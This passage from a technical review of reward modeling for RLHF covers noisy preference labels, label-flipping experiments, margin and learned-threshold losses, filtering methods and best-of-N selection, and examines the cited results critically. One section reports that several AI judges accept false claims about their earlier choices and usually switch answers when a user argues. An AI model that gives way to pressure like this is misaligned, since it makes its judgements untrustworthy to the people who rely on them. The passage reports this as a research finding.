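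The researchers then trained on the whole dataset, either flipping the suspect labels or smoothing them. Training without these changes reached the highest accuracy on the original held-out labels, but that accuracy peaked after about 4,500 steps and then declined. The models trained with flipped or smoothed labels were more stable and did better overall when the tests also included GPT-4's labels and the pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the annotators.

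Wang and colleagues attribute the first result to standard training overfitting to noise. But purely random mistakes in the training labels shouldn't help a model predict random mistakes in other labels. If a model trained the standard way predicts the annotators' held-out labels better, some of the suspect labels probably reflect preferences or biases that recur across the dataset. Some of the corrections may also have been wrong.

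In another of their results, the scores of chosen and rejected responses overlapped heavily at the best point in training. More passes through the data didn't fix this. Both sets of scores rose, but the difference between them stayed about the same. The loss depends only on this difference, so it doesn't prevent both scores from drifting upwards together.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested a version of this method on four datasets. Yeh and Li trained eight reward models on each dataset, averaged the score gaps for each pair, and either removed or flipped the pairs with the lowest averages. They also tried a committee of six public reward models, marking a pair as suspect when more than half of the models scored the rejected response higher. They trained Llama3-8B with DPO on each version of the data and used another public reward model to score the trained models' responses.

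| Treatment of suspect pairs | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Lowest gaps, removed | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Lowest gaps, flipped | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Outvoted by committee, removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Outvoted by committee, flipped | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Flipping the labels on the pairs with the lowest gaps made the language model worse on three datasets and left it unchanged on the fourth. Removing those pairs helped slightly on three datasets and hurt on UltraFeedback. These small gains are uncertain because Yeh and Li tried four cut-offs, from 10% to 40% of the data, and reported the best result. On HH-RLHF, removing 20% of the pairs gave 5.93 and removing 30% gave 6.33, which suggests that differences of a few tenths may be due to chance.

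Removing the pairs that the outside committee rejected improved results on every dataset. Using an outside committee avoids the circularity of sorting pairs with models trained on the same labels. But another reward model graded the results, and it may favor the same kinds of responses as the committee.

To find out why flipping labels did worse than removing pairs, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had rejected and 50 that it had kept. Many of the rejected pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to write product descriptions without any product data. The responses to these prompts were usually generic or made up, and flipping the label can't make such a pair informative. Some of the rejected pairs had correct labels, so flipping those labels added errors.

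*RLTHF* (2025) reports the opposite result for flipping. The researchers reversed the labels that their model rejected, which made up 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Language models trained with DPO on the reversed labels improved more than those trained on the originals. But the paper warns that wrong labels are hard to distinguish from pairs that are difficult to judge. Because the two results on HH-RLHF conflict, a negative gap is a reasonable basis for checking a label but a weak one for reversing it automatically.

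*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a way to reduce the circularity at scale. Its developers trained one reward model only on labels that people had verified and used it alongside their best ordinary reward model to choose which public pairs to keep, reducing 40 million pairs to 26 million. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks, though the amount of data also contributed.

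### Annotators who don't notice a swapped choice

If people aren't firmly attached to their choices, a label may be a poor record of what they want. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with 50 people recruited online, who each compared 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF. After some choices, a new page showed the selected response and asked why they had chosen it. On four of the 20 trials, the page secretly showed the other response and described it as the participant's choice.

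Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed a different answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

The 91% figure probably understates how stable preferences are. Wu's AI raters classified each reason by which response it described. Only 21% of the reasons clearly matched the swapped response, while 34.5% matched the response the person had originally picked and 35.5% were too vague to classify. Someone who wrote about the original response may not have read the new page closely, so their reason doesn't show that their preference changed.

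The swap also came after the choice, when an ordinary annotation system would already have recorded the participant's selection, so failing to notice the swap wouldn't corrupt the label. The experiment shows that people can defend a choice they didn't make, but the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people repeated 68% of their choices, is more direct evidence of how often labels would change.

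Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models acting as judges. After each model picked a response, Wu calmly told it that it had picked the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. The judges could usually consult the reasons they had given earlier in the conversation. When Wu asked for a choice without reasons, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

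Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly stated the judge's choice but argued that the other response was better, the median judge switched to that response 91% of the time. Questioning an AI judge's labels may therefore change them without improving them.

### Flipping labels at random

In the third experiment, Wu trained reward models on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF after flipping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. Wu trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) with five random seeds per condition and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters) with three, then tested every model on the same 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

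The mean score gap shrank as the flip rate rose. In curves that Wu fitted to the results, the gap halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy changed much less at first. For DeBERTa, it fell by 0.9 percentage points at a flip rate of 10%, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. At 50%, where the labels contain no information about preferences, it had fallen by 17.4 points, to chance.

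The flip formula from the training loss gives a prediction for these halving points. If g is a pair's ideal gap without flips, flips halve it at the rate

e = ¼ × [1 − tanh²(g/4)],

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. A pair with a 70% majority has an ideal gap of 0.85, which halves at a flip rate of about 24%. For a 90% majority, the rate is 19%, and for a 99% majority it is 8%. The rate can never exceed 25%, because tanh² is never negative.

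The formula gives DeBERTa's 16.3% when the majority is about 94%. Most pairs in HH-RLHF probably have smaller majorities, but the clear pairs contribute most to the mean because their gaps are widest, and those gaps also shrink fastest.

Gemma's 32.6% is above the theoretical limit. Wu suggests that a larger network is more robust to flipped labels, but network size alone can't change the limit if the gaps match the log odds of the labels. Gemma's gaps must have differed from the ideal ones, either before or after the flips. Wu also trained no models with flip rates between 30% and 50%, so the halving point depends on a curve fitted across that range and on only three seeds. Errors already in HH-RLHF don't explain the excess, because the formula starts from a majority that already includes them.

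### Why accuracy hides the damage

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each score gap, meaning which response scores higher. Randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels shrinks the ideal gaps without changing their signs, so with unlimited data, a reward model trained with 30% of its labels flipped would rank every pair as well as one trained on the original labels.

With limited data, flipped labels cause some wrong rankings. Flipping each label with probability e multiplies the majority's lead by 1 − 2e, while the random variation in the labels stays about the same. For close pairs, finding the majority's favourite therefore takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

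| Labels flipped | Ideal gap for a 70% majority | Equivalent share of unflipped labels | DeBERTa's loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 64% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 0.49 | 36% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.32 | 16% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 17.4 points |

Flipping 30% of the labels is thus roughly like throwing away 84% of the data. The resulting loss of accuracy can be small, because reward models often gain little accuracy from more data. OpenAI's researchers estimated that doubling their summary dataset raised accuracy by about 1.1 points. At that rate, losing 84% of the data, or halving it about 2.6 times, would lower accuracy by about 3 points.

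Errors in the test labels make the drop in accuracy look smaller than it is. If 24.5% of the test labels favour the worse response, as estimated earlier for HH-RLHF, a reward model that starts ranking a pair wrongly will sometimes match a wrong label and be marked correct. A 4.5-point drop in measured accuracy then means that the share of pairs ranked correctly has fallen by about 9 points.

The overall accuracy also does not show how many rankings changed. At a flip rate of 10%, Wu found that DeBERTa ordered 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of the pairs must have gone from matching their label to contradicting it, and about 5.2% the other way. Retraining with another random seed would probably have caused some of these changes anyway.

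The mean gap shows the damage earlier but exaggerates it. Halving every score would halve the gap without changing any rankings, so Wu is wrong to treat a halved gap as a halved reward signal. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, DeBERTa's accuracy of about 67% without flips implies a mean gap of 0.45 standard deviations, and its accuracy at a 30% flip rate implies one of 0.33. Separability therefore fell by about a quarter, while the raw gap fell by more than half. A developer with only one reward model can't use its raw gap to estimate label noise, because there is no clean model to compare it with.

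### Other datasets and larger models

Wu's experiment used one dataset and fairly small networks. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) had earlier flipped labels in four datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. Shen and colleagues call the datasets "extremely noise invariant".

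The worst result came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which kept 79% of its original accuracy on HH-RLHF. That figure understates the loss, because random guessing is right 50% of the time. If the model's original accuracy was 70%, it fell to 55%, about three quarters of the way to chance. The two smaller networks kept 89% and 90% on the same dataset, which counts against the idea that larger networks reliably tolerate more noise. The chat version of Llama 2 kept 93%, but its training had already included part of HH-RLHF.

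Shen and colleagues also found that flipping labels moved the predicted probabilities towards 50%, as expected from the loss. The probabilities moved faster for HH-RLHF and a dataset of chatbot comparisons from LMSYS than for the other two datasets, which may mean that the first two contained more noise to begin with.

For UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels improved calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and results. The average calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The original model was probably overconfident, and the flips made its score gaps smaller. Good calibration therefore doesn't guarantee clean labels, and a reward model that gave every pair a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but unable to rank responses.

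*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a more realistic kind of noise. The researchers drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so close pairs got the wrong label nearly half the time and clear pairs rarely did. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones. Performance still followed the scaling curve their theory predicts, though slightly less closely. They suggest that when labels are noisy, it takes more comparisons for the errors to average out.

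### Flipping clear pairs or close pairs

Wu also tested whether it matters which labels are wrong. One set of reward models trained with flipped labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, which Wu calls easy pairs, and another with flipped labels on the 30% with the smallest margins, the hard pairs. Flipping the hard pairs almost eliminated the score gaps in both networks, and DeBERTa reordered 40% of the test pairs. Flipping the easy pairs left the gaps largely intact, and DeBERTa reordered 23%.

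Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs do far more damage than errors on clear ones. If that is right, experiments that flip labels at random would understate the harm from ordinary annotation errors, since people presumably make more errors on ambiguous pairs.

However, this result is hard to reconcile with the training loss. Suppose 88% of labels favour the better response in clear pairs and 52.5% do so in close pairs. Flipping every label changes the ideal score gap from 0.10 to −0.10 in close pairs and from 2 to −2 in clear pairs. Flipping the clear pairs should do far more harm, because it trains the model to score the worse response higher where the difference is most obvious.

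Wu's result also conflicts with what Wang and colleagues found on the same dataset. If a strongly negative gap counts as a small margin, Wu's hard pairs would include most of the pairs whose labels Wang and colleagues reversed with good results. If only gaps near zero count, the hard pairs would resemble the groups from which a new reward model learned almost nothing, so reversing them should make little difference. Wu doesn't specify which definition applies or which model supplied the margins. Until someone repeats the experiment with these details specified, it is weak evidence that errors on close pairs are especially harmful.

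The evidence that people would be most easily misled on close pairs is also indirect. It comes from the AI judges, which accepted false claims about their choices more often when their preference was "weak". Wu counted a preference as weak if the judge's choice differed from the human label, which doesn't show that the judge found the two responses similar.

### Choosing responses with a corrupted reward model

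Finally, Wu tested how flipped labels affect best-of-N. A Gemma model generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Wu used reward models trained at each flip rate to select the highest-scoring response from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, then scored the selected responses with the reward model trained on the original labels.

When the reward model was trained on unflipped labels, choosing from more responses raised the grade by up to 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose and was essentially zero at 50%. But at every flip rate, including 50%, the reward model's score for the response it chose kept rising with the number of responses, so a developer who looked only at that score would think the selection was working.

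The score rises with N because each pick is the highest-scoring of N responses. The highest of 64 random numbers from a normal distribution lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, so even a reward model that scored responses at random would give its picks higher scores as N grew. The scores from the model trained with half its labels flipped weren't quite random, because they had a rank correlation of 0.39 with response length. Picking the highest score would therefore often have meant picking a longer answer.

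The grades depend on treating the model trained on the original labels as correct. That model learned from HH-RLHF, including its existing errors, and it was also grading selections based on its own training labels. A lower grade shows that a corrupted reward model picks responses that the original-label model scores lower. Human judgements of the selected responses are needed to tell whether people would like them less too. In a simulation with known true rewards, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that noisier labels led to worse choices, but its networks were tiny and its reward functions were simple mathematical curves.

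## Tests of training methods meant to widen the gap

Multiplying every score by ten makes every gap ten times wider without changing any ranking, but it can make the preference probabilities computed from the scores less accurate. If people prefer one of two responses 69% of the time, a gap of 0.8 matches that rate and gives an average loss of 0.62 on new labels. A gap of 8 implies that only about 1 person in 3,000 would choose the other response, when 31% do, and the average loss rises to 2.48.

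Wider gaps alone are not evidence that a training method works. A better method has to rank more pairs correctly, predict people's choices more accurately, or widen the gaps by more than it widens their spread. It has to do this on held-out pairs, because a flexible network can widen the gaps on its training pairs by memorising the labels.

### Margin terms

When Meta's annotators picked a response, they also rated how much better it was. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, used these ratings to change the training loss to

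loss = −log σ(score gap − m),

where the margin m depends on the rating. In their larger setting, m is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better/unsure". The smaller setting uses 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With m = 3, a gap of 3 costs as much as a gap of 0 does under the standard loss, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart for longer.

They trained Meta's helpfulness model with each setting and measured its accuracy on the same held-out pairs.

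| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margins raised overall accuracy by about half a percentage point. Meta held back 1,000 pairs from each of 14 batches of annotations, so even if the test included all of them, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. Testing the models on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that, but the gain is still small. The gain was clearest where annotators strongly preferred one response.

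The margin term also has no effect on pairs rated as negligibly different, because their margin is zero, and annotators gave more pairs that rating as Meta's chat model improved. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because the improvement from it shrank as the data grew.

Touvron and colleagues also found that margins pushed scores towards the extremes, splitting the histogram of test scores into two groups, and that the larger margin made the split stronger. With an accuracy of 63%, each group must have contained many chosen and many rejected responses. Part of the split could come from the scale, because Meta uses the logistic function to convert raw scores to a range from 0 to 1. If the raw scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the converted scores form a single hump around 0.5. Tripling the raw scores produces two humps near 0 and 1 without changing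 any ranking.

Margins are most misleading where annotators are strongly divided. Suppose 60% of annotators rate response A significantly better and 40% rate response B significantly better. The standard loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41, which correctly implies that 60% prefer A. With a margin of 3 in both directions, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.32, which implies that 91% prefer A, so the wider gap reflects annotators' preferences less accurately.

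Margins partly answer the objection that comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose annotators split evenly, but those who prefer A call it significantly better and those who prefer B call it only slightly better. The standard loss gives a gap of 0. With a margin of 3 for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better", the ideal gap is half the difference between the margins, or 1 in favour of A.

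### Thresholds learned from graded ratings

A developer who uses margins has to guess their size. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the equivalent values from the data. They use HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which have seven ratings, from "B is significantly better" through "about the same" to "A is significantly better". Six thresholds divide the possible score gaps into seven ranges, one for each rating. If the range for "A is slightly better" runs from 0.5 to 1.5, the model gives that rating the probability

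σ(1.5 − gap) − σ(0.5 − gap),

and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's actual rating. This probability is highest at a gap of 1, so a gap can be too wide as well as too narrow. The top rating has no upper limit. Its loss is −log σ(gap − highest threshold), which is exactly the margin loss with a learned margin.

Afsharrad and colleagues compare their method with the margin loss and two other simple ways to use ratings. One multiplies the standard loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the strength of the preference. The other uses soft labels, which treat "significantly better" as a 95% chance that the response is preferred and "slightly better" as a 75% chance. The following table gives the ideal gap under each loss in three invented cases, with assumed values of ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 for the learned thresholds.

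| Loss | Everyone rates A slightly better | 60% rate A significantly better, 40% rate B significantly better | Half rate A significantly better, half rate B slightly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Infinite | 0.41 | 0 |
| Margins of 3, 2, 1 | Infinite | 2.32 | 1.00 |
| Loss multiplied by 3, 2, 1 | Infinite | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Soft labels | 1.10 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Learned thresholds | 1.00 | 2.32 | 1.45 |

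Learned thresholds give even a single "slightly better" label a finite ideal score gap, which solves one problem with the standard loss. But like margins, they exaggerate the majority's preference on strongly divided pairs.

The researchers trained three networks with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, for a total of twelve comparisons. The version with symmetric thresholds beat all three simpler methods in seven of them. Its average accuracy across all twelve was about 2 points higher than that of margins or multiplied losses, and about 4 points higher than that of soft labels. The gain varied a lot. For example, after training on HelpSteer2, the method scored 4 points higher than the margin loss on RewardBench with a Llama network, but the two scored the same with a Zephyr network.

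On RewardBench, the new model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for the model trained with the standard loss. Rescaling the scores could not cause this drop. The paper puts more weight on the size of the errors. When the standard model ranked a pair wrongly, the rejected response led by 3.83 on average, compared with 0.50 for the new model. The largest errors also shrank, from about 20 to less than 2.5. But both figures fell by a factor of about eight, as they would if every score were divided by eight, so the comparison doesn't show that the new model's errors are smaller relative to its other gaps.

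A test on 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs controls better for the scale of the scores. After training reward models with the simpler losses, the researchers fitted thresholds to their fixed scores, which should remove any advantage that comes only from scale. The model that had learned thresholds during training predicted 72.5% of the ratings to within one level, compared with 48.7% for the best of the others. Its average error was 1.06 levels, compared with 1.73, 2.18 and 2.67 for the others.

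Those three results are suspiciously poor. If all seven ratings were equally common, predicting "about the same" for every pair would give an average error of 1.71 levels. Well-fitted thresholds should do at least that well, so the fitting may have failed. If it did, the test overstates the benefit of learning thresholds during training.

The tests with noisy ratings are also less demanding than they sound. Shifting ratings by one level, even all of them, hardly affected RewardBench accuracy, but such a shift rarely changes which response the rating favours, and the thresholds can move to compensate. Replacing 25% of ratings with random ones did no harm either, but a random rating favours the wrong response only three times in seven, so this reverses about 11% of the preferences. With a similar share of its labels flipped (10%), Wu's DeBERTa model, trained with the standard loss, lost only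 0.9 points.

### Preference strength from response times and agreement

Most preference datasets don't record how strongly annotators preferred one response over the other. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) infer this from other information, such as how long an annotator took to choose. People tend to choose faster when one option is clearly better, but some people are faster than others, and long texts take longer to read. *ResponseRank* therefore compares these times only within groups, for example among the choices of one annotator.

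Within each group, they rank the comparisons from the fastest choice to the slowest and add an artificial item with a gap of 0 at the end. Training then raises the probability of this order under a model that picks items one at a time, each with probability proportional to the exponential of its gap. Suppose a group has two comparisons, and the reward model gives the fast choice a gap of 1.7 and the slow one a gap of 0.5. The probability of the observed order is

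e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.42.

If the two gaps were swapped, the probability would be only 0.17. The loss therefore favours a wider gap for the faster choice, and including the artificial item makes it favour positive gaps for both. When a group has only one comparison, the method is identical to standard Bradley-Terry training.

Kaufmann and colleagues propose a measure of whether the gaps have the right relative sizes. It is the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the gaps in randomly drawn pairs, ignoring which response is better. Multiplying all scores by ten leaves it unchanged. A model with perfect accuracy can still do badly on this measure if its gaps are no wider for clear pairs than for close ones. Because the measure ignores direction, a model that ranked every pair backwards could get a perfect result. Calculating it requires the true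 quality of each response, which researchers only know in simulations.

In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank performed as well as the standard loss with 61% to 83% of the data. Shuffling the response times made it notably worse, so the times must have helped. But response times were not useful on real data from MultiPref, the dataset where four people judged each pair. The researchers suggest this is because annotators also had to explain their choices and rate several qualities, which obscured how long the choice itself took.

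They then ranked the MultiPref comparisons by other signals. Ranking by annotators' own ratings of preference strength raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points over the standard loss, which could easily be due to chance. Ranking by agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points and needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the standard loss. Even random rankings improved accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs, though not on RewardBench 2, so part of the gain on MultiPref came from the ranking loss reducing overfitting.

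Agreement among labelers is probably the best of these signals because it is closest to what the score gap should represent. The ideal gap is the log odds of the labels, and a single label gives almost no information about those odds. Ranking by agreement trains the model to give narrow gaps to pairs that divide labelers, even when both sides feel strongly and a margin term would widen the gap. But ranking by agreement requires several labels for each pair, and a developer who can afford those could also train on all of them directly.

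### Filtering out suspect labels

The methods described so far treat each label as correct about which response is better and are meant to learn how strong the preference is. Other methods are meant to ignore wrong labels. This is difficult because, as in the experiments on suspect labels, a reward model trained on wrong labels is poor at identifying them.

*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) trains two reward models together to reduce this problem. At the start of each pass through the data, the method sorts the pairs from the widest score gap to the narrowest. In every batch, each model selects the pairs on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them. Each model keeps 80% of the batch, or 70% when the researchers have flipped 40% of the labels.

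The following table gives RewardBench accuracy for models with 3 billion parameters trained on HH-RLHF, including versions with parts of the method removed.

| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| One model, pairs sorted but not filtered | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| One model that filters its own data | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
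| Two models that filter for each other, pairs unsorted | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Two models that filter for each other, pairs sorted | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

The full method added 10 to 11 points at every noise level. Sorting the pairs without discarding any added about 7 points, which is most of the improvement on this dataset. Filtering helped further, and the results support using a second model for it, since the variant in which a model filtered its own data did worst of the four.

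On HH-RLHF, the method's advantage didn't grow with the share of flipped labels, perhaps because so many of the dataset's labels are doubtful to begin with. On the more carefully selected Skywork dataset, the advantage grew from 2.3 points with no labels flipped to 8.8 points with 40% flipped, as we would expect if filtering works.

In the same experiments, changing the dataset improved accuracy more than any change of method did. With the standard loss and the same network, training on Skywork instead of HH-RLHF raised RewardBench accuracy from 66.5% to 83.9%, though Skywork's pairs may simply be more similar to the benchmark's.

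Successful filtering can increase the overlap between chosen and rejected scores in the training data. If 40% of the labels are flipped, a perfect reward model scores the chosen response below the rejected one in those pairs. Zhang and colleagues report roughly this pattern, with positive gaps for most clean pairs and negative gaps for most flipped ones. Training until every chosen response scored higher would teach the model the labeling errors.

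Filtering by loss can't distinguish an error from a minority preference. The researchers group ambiguous pairs with noise, although they found some of these pairs hard for people to judge. Suppose that in 100 similar comparisons, 70 annotators prefer a short answer and 30 a long one. The 20 labels with the highest loss all come from the minority, so discarding them leaves 70 labels against 10 and widens the ideal score gap from 0.85 to 1.95. The model still ranks the short answer higher, but its scores now imply that 87.5% of people prefer it, instead of 70%.

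### Matching labels to similar responses

Another way to find suspect labels is to compare each one with the labels of similar responses. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, do this with a method called SelectiveRM. It uses labels for single responses, such as helpful or unhelpful, instead of pairs. The cost of matching the label of response i with the predicted score of response j is

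cost = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(label of i, score of j),

where z is a numerical representation of the text and ℓ is the ordinary prediction loss. A match is cheap if the two texts are similar and the score fits the label. An algorithm finds the cheapest way to match a fixed share of the data, and the reward model trains only on those matches. If a response has a bad label while similar responses get good scores, its label is expensive to match and tends to drop out.

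The researchers flipped labels in three training sets and left the test labels unchanged. They measured how much of the variation in the test labels each method explained. ILDE, an earlier method for noisy labels, was the strongest of the alternatives.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.7% | 39.5% | 64.2% |
| ILDE | 27.5% | 45.6% | 75.2% |
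| SelectiveRM | 30.8% | 46.1% | 77.2% |

Ignoring some of the labels clearly helped, but SelectiveRM was only slightly better than ILDE. These figures aren't comparable to the accuracy of the paired reward models above, because predicting the label of a single response is a different task. Training on single responses also counteracts prompt offsets.

The method works best when the share of data it matches is close to the share of correct labels, which developers usually have to estimate. Pan and colleagues used an automatic tool that flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF as suspect. If people chose wrongly that often and independently, two of them would agree on only 52% of pairs, but Anthropic measured 63% agreement. The tool apparently labeled every chosen response good and every rejected one bad, since it counted 321,600 labels for 160,800 pairs. But a rejected response to one prompt can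 easily be better than a chosen response to another. At least some of the 39% therefore probably reflects overlap between responses to different prompts rather than annotation error, and a developer who discarded all of it would lose many correct labels.

### Weighting pairs by their effect on trusted data

Developers with a small set of trusted labels can avoid judging the other labels by the model's own loss. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) give every training pair an initial weight of 1. They train a reward model with the standard loss and calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed the trained model's loss on the trusted pairs. They then lower the weights of pairs that increased this loss, raise the weights of pairs that reduced it, and repeat.

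In their main test, the researchers trained on 155,577 choices by users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The trusted set was 6,796 pairs about science, mathematics and coding, and the test set was another 6,796 pairs of the same kind. Weighting lowered the loss on the test pairs from 0.663 to 0.557, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. If every pair had the same gap and the gaps fitted the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap would have risen from 0.50 to 1.12 and accuracy from 62% to 75%. The actual accuracy may have changed by less, because better scaling of the scores also lowers the loss.

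The ordinary model didn't have the information in the trusted pairs, so a fair comparison has to let it use them too. The researchers therefore tried adding the trusted pairs to the training data instead of using them to set the weights. The best results came from using 250 trusted pairs to set the weights and the rest for training, which beat training on all the trusted pairs at every dataset size they tried.

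Weighting also limited the damage from bad data. When Driss and colleagues mixed in pairs from suspected bots, ordinary training gave worse results, and weighting restored performance in almost all cases. Without weights, adding 110,000 labels from an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, to 45,000 human labels was no better than using the human labels alone, but with weights the combination gave the lowest loss.

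Weights can also be chosen for a goal other than reducing the training loss. In one experiment, the researchers chose weights to make the reward model's average scores rank chatbots in the same order as human votes. On nine sets of chatbots left out of training, the median rank correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.83 without weights. Training a reward model directly to match the ranking did worse than ordinary training. An average score includes the prompt offsets, so the weights may have helped by favouring pairs that happen to make the offsets less misleading.

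Calculating the weights takes a lot of compute, but they can be reused. A simple formula that predicts a pair's weight from its text, fitted with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, also improved models of up to 7 billion. The larger limitation is that somebody has to choose the trusted data. If the population is divided and the trusted annotators are all on one side, the method will give more weight to training labels that agree with them. The gaps will become wider and more accurate for that group but less accurate for everyone else.

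### Controlling the level and spread of scores

None of the methods for paired data directly constrains the prompt offsets. *On the Robustness of Reward Models* (2025) proposes a penalty that does, by pulling the sum of all the scores in a training batch towards zero. Let t be the sum of the two scores in a pair. For a batch of N randomly chosen pairs, the average size of the squared sum is

N × (variance of t) + N² × (mean of t)².

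Raising the chosen score and lowering the rejected score by the same amount widens the gap but leaves t unchanged. The penalty therefore affects the offsets and the overall level but does not directly affect the gaps. Eisenstein and colleagues used a penalty on each pair's sum, which has a similar effect but puts less weight on the overall level.

Penalties like these reduce pooled overlap without improving the model's ranking. In the earlier example of a model that gets 31% of pairs wrong, removing the offsets completely would reduce the shared area of the histograms from 88% to 72% and leave the errors unchanged. If the penalty improves accuracy in practice, it must be because restraining extreme scores helps the network to generalise. The penalty may also make it harder to pick the best responses from the whole dataset, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found when they subtracted the prompt-level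 averages.

Labels with an absolute meaning can fix the level of the scores more usefully. For Llama 2's safety model, Touvron and colleagues added a second loss that trained the model to distinguish safe from unsafe responses. The share of unsafe responses that scored below a fixed threshold rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, while pairwise accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. A safety label can teach the model that both responses in a pair are unsafe, which a comparison between them can't do. The higher share isn't conclusive by itself, because lowering every score would also raise it, while putting more safe responses below the threshold.

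### Written reasoning and distributions of scores

If a reward model can't detect a difference between two responses, changing the loss may not help. A language model that reasons in writing before it gives a score can work through a calculation or check an instruction step by step. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, did better on maths than the best conventional reward model, but worse on the Focus subset and on average. The models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

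Judges that write whole-number grades also often give two responses the same grade. Suppose a judge would give response A a 7 with probability 60% and an 8 with probability 40%, and response B a 7 with probability 80% and an 8 with probability 20%. The most likely grade is 7 for both. If the judge grades each response once at random, the grades tie 56% of the time, and B gets the higher grade 12% of the time. Averaging over the probabilities gives 7.4 for A and 7.2 for B, which shows a preference for A that single grades usually hide.

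A gap of 0.2 is still small, and widening it would be a mistake without evidence that people clearly prefer A. A developer who keeps only the average score also loses the spread, which the model from *Diverging Preferences* used to tell indifference from disagreement.

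## Ranking responses and combining scores

Overlapping scores cause more problems in some uses than in others. Picking the best of several answers to one question only requires ranking them correctly. Rejecting bad answers, comparing chatbots and adding a safety score to a helpfulness score also depend on the level and spread of the scores, which the usual training loss constrains only loosely.

### Choosing among responses to one prompt

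In best-of-N, narrow gaps between scores do no harm by themselves. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all responses correctly is optimal for best-of-N, whatever N is and whichever language model writes the responses. This holds even if the gaps are all 0.01. Real reward models get part of the order wrong, and a short calculation shows roughly how much those errors worsen the results.

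Assume that the scores and the true quality of the responses to a prompt follow a joint normal distribution with correlation c. For two random responses, the difference in score and the difference in quality are then also jointly normal with correlation c, and the reward model orders the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. The chance that both are positive is 1/2 − arccos(c)/(2π), a result that *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) uses in one of its proofs. The chance that both are negative is the same, so

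pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π.

On average, the highest of N scores is m standard deviations above the mean, where m is the expected maximum of N standard normal numbers. Only a fraction c of this advantage carries over to quality, so the expected gain in quality from best-of-N is c × m standard deviations.

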